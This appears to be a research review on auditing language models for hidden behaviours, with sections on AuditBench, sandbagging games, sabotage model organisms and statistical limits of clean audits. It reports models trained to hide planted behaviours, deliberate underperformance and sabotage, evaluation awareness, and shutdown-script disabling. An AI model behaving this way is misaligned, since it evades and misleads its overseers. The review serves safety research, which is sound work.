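Comparing tools requires more than one hidden aim. Bricken and colleagues had already tested a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench is larger, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that cover 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, one secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another invents citations on AI safety.

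The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model either on chats that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to stop it from confessing. One method trained the model on evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The average over all 56 models varied a good deal with the tool:

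| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor supplies, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the bulk prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

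"In bulk" means a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without this help, the investigator never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The five tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models given the harsher training, they made the investigator slightly worse. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

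An SAE did help in one case. On one model, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) and in 15 with bulk text completion, which doesn't use the model's internals.

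Another model writes code that passes only the specific tests it has been shown. For this model, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. These were a good clue, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also had summaries describing how another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on, but mistook this for flattery. A stronger investigator might have learned more from the same evidence.

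### Games with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an investigator that always suspects something is not penalised for it. The UK AI Security Institute's game on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, also included models that did not sandbag. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. Some of the five, including two that did not sandbag, had odd but harmless habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

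The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also responded to the harmless habits, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

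The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test, including in experiments the researchers ran after the game. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. In the end, the auditors correctly classified two of the five models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed earlier, but became unsure about the other one because they ran out of time to try the training on the one task where it underperformed.

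*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses training purely for detection. It studies five small test models, each with a tendency, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, that appears only in narrow circumstances. The researchers trained each model, alongside a control without the tendency, on 450 blatant examples of it, and allowed only a small share of the weights to change. In all five cases, the model with the hidden tendency learned the blatant version faster than the control. To use this method, an auditor would need to suspect the right behaviour beforehand and have a suitable control.

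Auditors did much better against models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two innocent versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had caught the other two in individual transcripts, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most suspicious scores.

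### What the missed behaviours have in common

AuditBench plants the same 14 behaviours with every training method, so differences in success between the methods can't be due to the kind of behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that were trained on demonstrations and given the harsher training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

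Detection also depends on the kind of behaviour. By chatting, the investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. With chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users' mistakes in only 17. It rarely found the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and none of the tools that read activations helped. Bulk user messages worked very well for this model because, when asked to write as a user, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up.

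That success again depended on a trace of the training data. For models trained on documents, the best tool was having the model continue raw text, which found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. This result probably depended on such a trace too, because a model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more of them.

The missed behaviours therefore tend to appear only in a particular situation, in models whose training left few clues for an auditor to find by chance. They can be described clearly, for example as "writes code that passes only the tests it has seen". Every AuditBench behaviour began as a written description, from which another model produced the training data. Games built this way can measure how well auditors search, but not whether they would recognise a behaviour that nobody knows how to describe.

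### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The traces can be surprisingly strong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each one and the original model on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

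$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is a middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $n$, and $N$ is 10,000. If training had changed only how the model handles the relevant subject, this average should contain little about that subject. But when the researchers added the difference back to a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with a text about cakes. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

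Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by favouring cakes in every context. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

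A behaviour that arises over long and varied training would probably leave less of this kind of trace. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military conversations. Most of the training methods added the quirk after the model was finished. The most realistic one altered some of the data in an original training stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else that stage teaches.

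The researchers adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often, then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens. Readability still varied widely. The realistic method often gave less readable models, and models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to read. The other training methods had no consistent ranking across quirks, tools and underlying models. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

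This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but it comes from very small models, and even the realistic method changed only one late stage of training. The FIBS probes' good results on hidden goals may not carry over either, because they came from models that were made to lie. Researchers have also done little to check how natural their test models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model keeps its general abilities and whether its text and activations look normal. According to that paper, the original study of the hidden-objective model measured only how often the planted behaviour appears.

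Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The UK institute trained its models directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A current model that chose to fail a test might write its plan in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. AuditBench also trained its models not to admit to their planted behaviours, and few models with natural faults will have had that training.

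### Behaviours that nobody planted

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which gives some evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and often before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

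NLAs also helped explain why Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong result. Their descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account, showing that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

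The audit also found signs that the model suspected, but did not say, that it was being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Nobody can check them against what the model believed, but they became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and less common when they steered it away, as expected if the signs track that awareness.

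Natural behaviours can therefore leave readable traces too. In the first two cases, however, the auditors had already seen the strange behaviour in the model's outputs and used NLAs to explain it. In the games, auditors have the harder task of finding a behaviour they haven't yet seen. The games also have a known number of behaviours to find, whereas nobody knows how many the Opus 4.6 audit missed.

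## What can an auditor conclude when nothing is found?

When an auditor tries every available method on a model and finds no sign of deception, either the model is not deceptive or the methods missed it. How reassuring the result is depends mostly on how likely the audit was to detect deception if it was there, and auditors can only estimate that likelihood from tests on other behaviours.

### What a clean audit is worth

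Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit should change an auditor's mind. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has the behaviour. Let $d$ be the chance that the audit detects the behaviour if the model has it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean audit, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

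Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion, and the audit detects the behaviour 60% of the time and raises false alarms 10% of the time. Then

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.4+0.8\times 0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.80}=10\%$$

so the clean audit halves the risk. With other detection rates and everything else the same, the result would be:

| Chance that the audit detects the behaviour | Remaining probability after a clean audit |
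|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 22% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.4% |

In the 10% row, the audit is no more likely to flag a model that has the hidden behaviour than one that doesn't, so a clean result gives no evidence either way. The 22% row is close to the success rate of AuditBench's investigators on the models that were hardest to audit.

An average detection rate can also hide behaviours that the audit rarely detects. Suppose that two thirds of the 20% risk comes from easy behaviours, which the audit would detect 85% of the time, and one third from hard ones, which it would detect only 10% of the time. The average is still 60%. After a clean audit, the probability of an easy behaviour falls from 13.3% to 2.3%, but the probability of a hard one rises slightly, from 6.7% to 6.8%. The clean result makes easy behaviours much less likely but does little to distinguish a model with a hard behaviour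 from a model with neither kind.

An auditor may learn almost nothing from a clean result if the model can recognise tests. On Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector could in principle have caused the misbehaviour directly, if the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

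### Four checks on an explanation

Auditors can't test an explanation of a behaviour they have never seen, but they can measure how much their methods explain of known behaviours that resemble the one they fear. Four checks are useful, starting with those that look for missing causes and ending with those that test whether the explanation works elsewhere.

The auditor first suppresses the parts the explanation names and leaves everything else in place. If the behaviour persists, something else can produce it. When Goel and colleagues steered against the refuse-and-redirect feature, Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered about 87% of the accuracy it had lost on questions that hinted at harm. The remaining loss could come from unnamed causes or from side effects of the steering.

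Self-repair complicates this check, because a backup that takes over after the suppression may do nothing in the intact model. Google DeepMind's team considers self-repair one of the main obstacles to full reverse engineering. If the behaviour disappears instead, the named parts may have been necessary, or the intervention may have damaged the model more broadly. The auditor should therefore suppress random parts of the same size for comparison, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

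If the behaviour persists, the next check is whether its cause lies in other features of the dictionary or outside the dictionary altogether. The auditor sets the whole activation to its average, confirms that the behaviour stops, and then restores only the unexplained remainder. Restoring only the features makes a useful comparison:

| With only the features restored | With only the remainder restored | Likely meaning |
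|---|---|---|
| Behaviour returns | No behaviour | The dictionary covers the behaviour, though the explanation may have named the wrong features |
| No behaviour | Behaviour returns | The remainder carries the behaviour, so better labels for existing features won't help |
| Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns | Either can produce the behaviour alone |
| No behaviour | No behaviour | The behaviour needs both, or the unusual activations broke the model |

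This is more informative than the size of the remainder, because a remainder with 5% of the variance could account for all of a rare behaviour or none of it. The result applies only to the layer and inputs the auditor tested.

An explanation can pass both of these checks and still fail on other inputs, so the third check is to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs from the explanation alone, and to write the predictions down before running the model. Google DeepMind's team did something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving mathematics problems. It occasionally did so even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They concluded from its chain of thought that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. If so, telling it that the shutdown took absolute priority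 should end the resistance. The model always complied when given that instruction.

The explanation did not carry over to every model. Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction. Similarly, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs one task. The parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

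Good predictions support an explanation only if they beat a simple baseline. If someone who has only read a few hundred of the model's past answers can predict new ones equally well, the internal explanation has added little. The most useful test inputs are therefore those on which the explanation and the past answers lead to different predictions.

As a last check, an auditor can compare methods that fail in different ways. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the behaviour is present, then runs two methods, each with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and both find nothing. The first result lowers the probability to 10%. If the methods' errors are independent, they would both miss a behaviour that is present only 16% of the time, and the second result lowers the probability to about 5%. If they always make the same errors, the second result adds nothing and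 the probability stays at 10%.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations are closer to the second case. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggests several methods that don't read activations and so probably have different weaknesses. An auditor could prevent many copies of a model from coordinating, ask them all the same questions, and look for contradictions. Or the auditor could edit the model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. Auditors can measure how independent two methods are by taking the planted behaviours that one method misses and counting how many the other catches.

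### No misses in 30 planted behaviours

Suppose an audit team finds all 30 of the behaviours that another team planted. Its true miss rate $m$ could still be above zero, because a team that misses a few per cent of behaviours will often get through 30 without a miss. The chance of that is

$$(1-m)^{30}$$

which falls to 5% when $m$ is 9.5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of such behaviours. A handy approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of tests.

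Much stronger claims need far more tests. Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If the audit alone had to meet that standard, auditors would need to find about 3,000 planted behaviours without missing any. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and its investigators missed many of them.

The calculation assumes that the 30 tests are independent. If they were ten variants each of three behaviours, and the team always found or missed all the variants of a behaviour together, it would have only three independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 63%. A team that used the same 30 behaviours to improve its methods would also get too favourable a result.

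The calculation also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of those that matter, which is harder to justify. Planted behaviours often leave traces of their training data, and each began as a description someone could write. Testing another thousand planted behaviours of the same kind would tighten the limit for that kind, but would still give no limit for behaviours that arise naturally or that nobody knows how to describe.

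### Estimating what two methods both missed

When an audit finds some problems, the overlap between those found by different methods gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a later catch have marks.

Suppose that one method finds 8 problems and another finds 6, with 4 in common. The second method found 4 of the first method's 8, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems. Since it found 6, the total should be about

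$$\frac{8\times 6}{4}=12$$

The two methods found 10 different problems between them, so about 2 remain.

This estimate is too low if both methods miss the same hard cases. If the model had another 20 problems that neither method could detect, the counts would still be 8, 6 and 4 and the estimate would still be 12, but the true total would be 32. The estimate is too high if the methods tend to find different problems. For example, a method that mainly finds problems visible in the model's answers will overlap very little with one that mainly finds problems in its silent reasoning.

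With counts this small, the estimate also depends heavily on which findings the auditors treat as the same problem. One method might report that a model adds chocolate to recipes, and another that it tries to please its reward model. If counting these as one problem gives an overlap of 4, as it might, counting them as two reduces the overlap to 3 and raises the estimate to 16.

The formula gives no estimate when neither audit method finds a problem, because it reduces to 0 divided by 0.

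### Does an auditor need a complete explanation?

A clean audit would be far more convincing if auditors understood the whole model, because they would then be able to see any hidden behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called working out what models are thinking a task of overriding importance. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

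Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument is too harsh on behavioural tests and too lenient on interpretability, which has deep problems of its own, such as superposition and the errors of its best tools. It is also very hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, because an auditor who finds none may have overlooked one. Nanda doubts that anyone knows whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

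One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Nanda's post proposed getting round this problem by running only the part of a model that people understand. If that part were 99.9% of the model, any deception in the other 0.1% would be gone. Auditors would not have to prove that the missing part is harmless, but they would need an explanation good enough to replace the model. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addressed. Another worry was that many pieces could each make sense and still combine into something unexpected.

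Nanda still expects interpretability to improve safety because its errors are partly independent of those of other methods. By the calculation above, adding even an imperfect method can therefore reduce the remaining risk considerably. But Nanda would probably start by monitoring the chain of thought, and is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might eventually achieve.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that completely reverse-engineering models was no longer its main goal. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also had substantial errors that seemed likely to persist. The team now judges its methods on proxy tasks, which can be done on current models and resemble what researchers will need to do with future ones. In the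 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had learned little in the first half of 2024 from trying to improve SAEs' reconstruction scores.

The team thinks a model contains readable structure that explains the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Past successes came from the readable structure, and the team is willing to ignore the tail or put an upper bound on its effects. Ignoring the tail may be fine for explaining why a model did something, but auditors need the bound to rule out a hidden behaviour, and nobody has yet shown how to get one for deception.

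Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team also concedes that the most important discoveries may come from open-ended research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

Leo Gao, the first author of the study of GPT-4's SAE, defends full understanding as a goal. In a 2024 comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Gao proposed measuring SAE progress by how much of the model's performance is preserved, expressed as training compute, and by whether people can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each feature is active. Requiring such explanations is much stricter than requiring a plausible label. Suppose a feature is active on every mention of Paris and also on a secret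 trigger phrase. The label "Paris" is sufficient, because every mention of Paris activates the feature, but it isn't necessary, because the trigger activates it too. An auditor who reads only the examples about Paris will miss the trigger, which an explanation that met Gao's standard would have to include.

Full understanding may be closer than SAE results suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata split each neuron in Qwen3 32B into two halves, one for positive values and one for negative, and examined what each half does. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis, and the percentages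 depend on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one counts.

If these figures hold up, they would make reading neurons directly much more attractive, but an auditor who found nothing still couldn't conclude that nothing was there. In a model with a million neurons, leaving 2% unread means leaving 20,000 unread, and silencing 13 neurons changed how often Llama gave harmful advice about pills. The auditor would have to show that the unread neurons don't contribute to the behaviour. An auditor could also know what each neuron does without knowing what they do together.

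Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the whole project. They doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp can describe a model that takes up terabytes, and they compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following every molecule. Any summary has to omit things, and it will tend to omit the edge cases, where much of the risk lies. They also point to a poor track record. For example, researchers used saliency maps to show which parts of an image mattered to a model, until a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values.

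The point about edge cases is strong for clean audits, since a rare hidden behaviour is an edge case by definition. The argument from size is weaker, because explaining one behaviour doesn't require summarising the whole model in a paragraph, and software can search an explanation too long for anyone to remember. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which identifies and controls broad patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so the comparison isn't neutral. Representation engineering also requires researchers to choose a concept to look for, so it can still miss a behaviour that nobody thought of.

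Christopher Potts (2025) answers similar doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Determinism does make experiments easy to repeat, but a deterministic system can still have no short description. Potts also lists cases in which analysis led to better models. These cases show that partial understanding is useful, but few sceptics would need to deny that.

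On safety, Potts concedes much more. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to explain or fix the problem. If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term, but would also invest in interpretability to support those tests and to prepare for when they start to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came shortly afterwards, is an early example of such a failure.

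Anthropic, whose researchers produced much of the work on dictionaries and attribution graphs, has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at several levels of abstraction.

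Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Reading what models write may also become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Nanda's 2025 case for starting with the chain of thought. Finally, somebody has to find out why models have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

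These reasons show that Anthropic has more pressing uses for its researchers, not that full decomposition is impossible. The new priorities also differ in how much they help an auditor who finds nothing. An investigation of an attack starts with known behaviour, so it can succeed with a partial explanation. Monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model never writes down has to work on behaviour nobody has seen, so finding nothing will be reassuring only if the team can measure how often the monitoring misses such thoughts.
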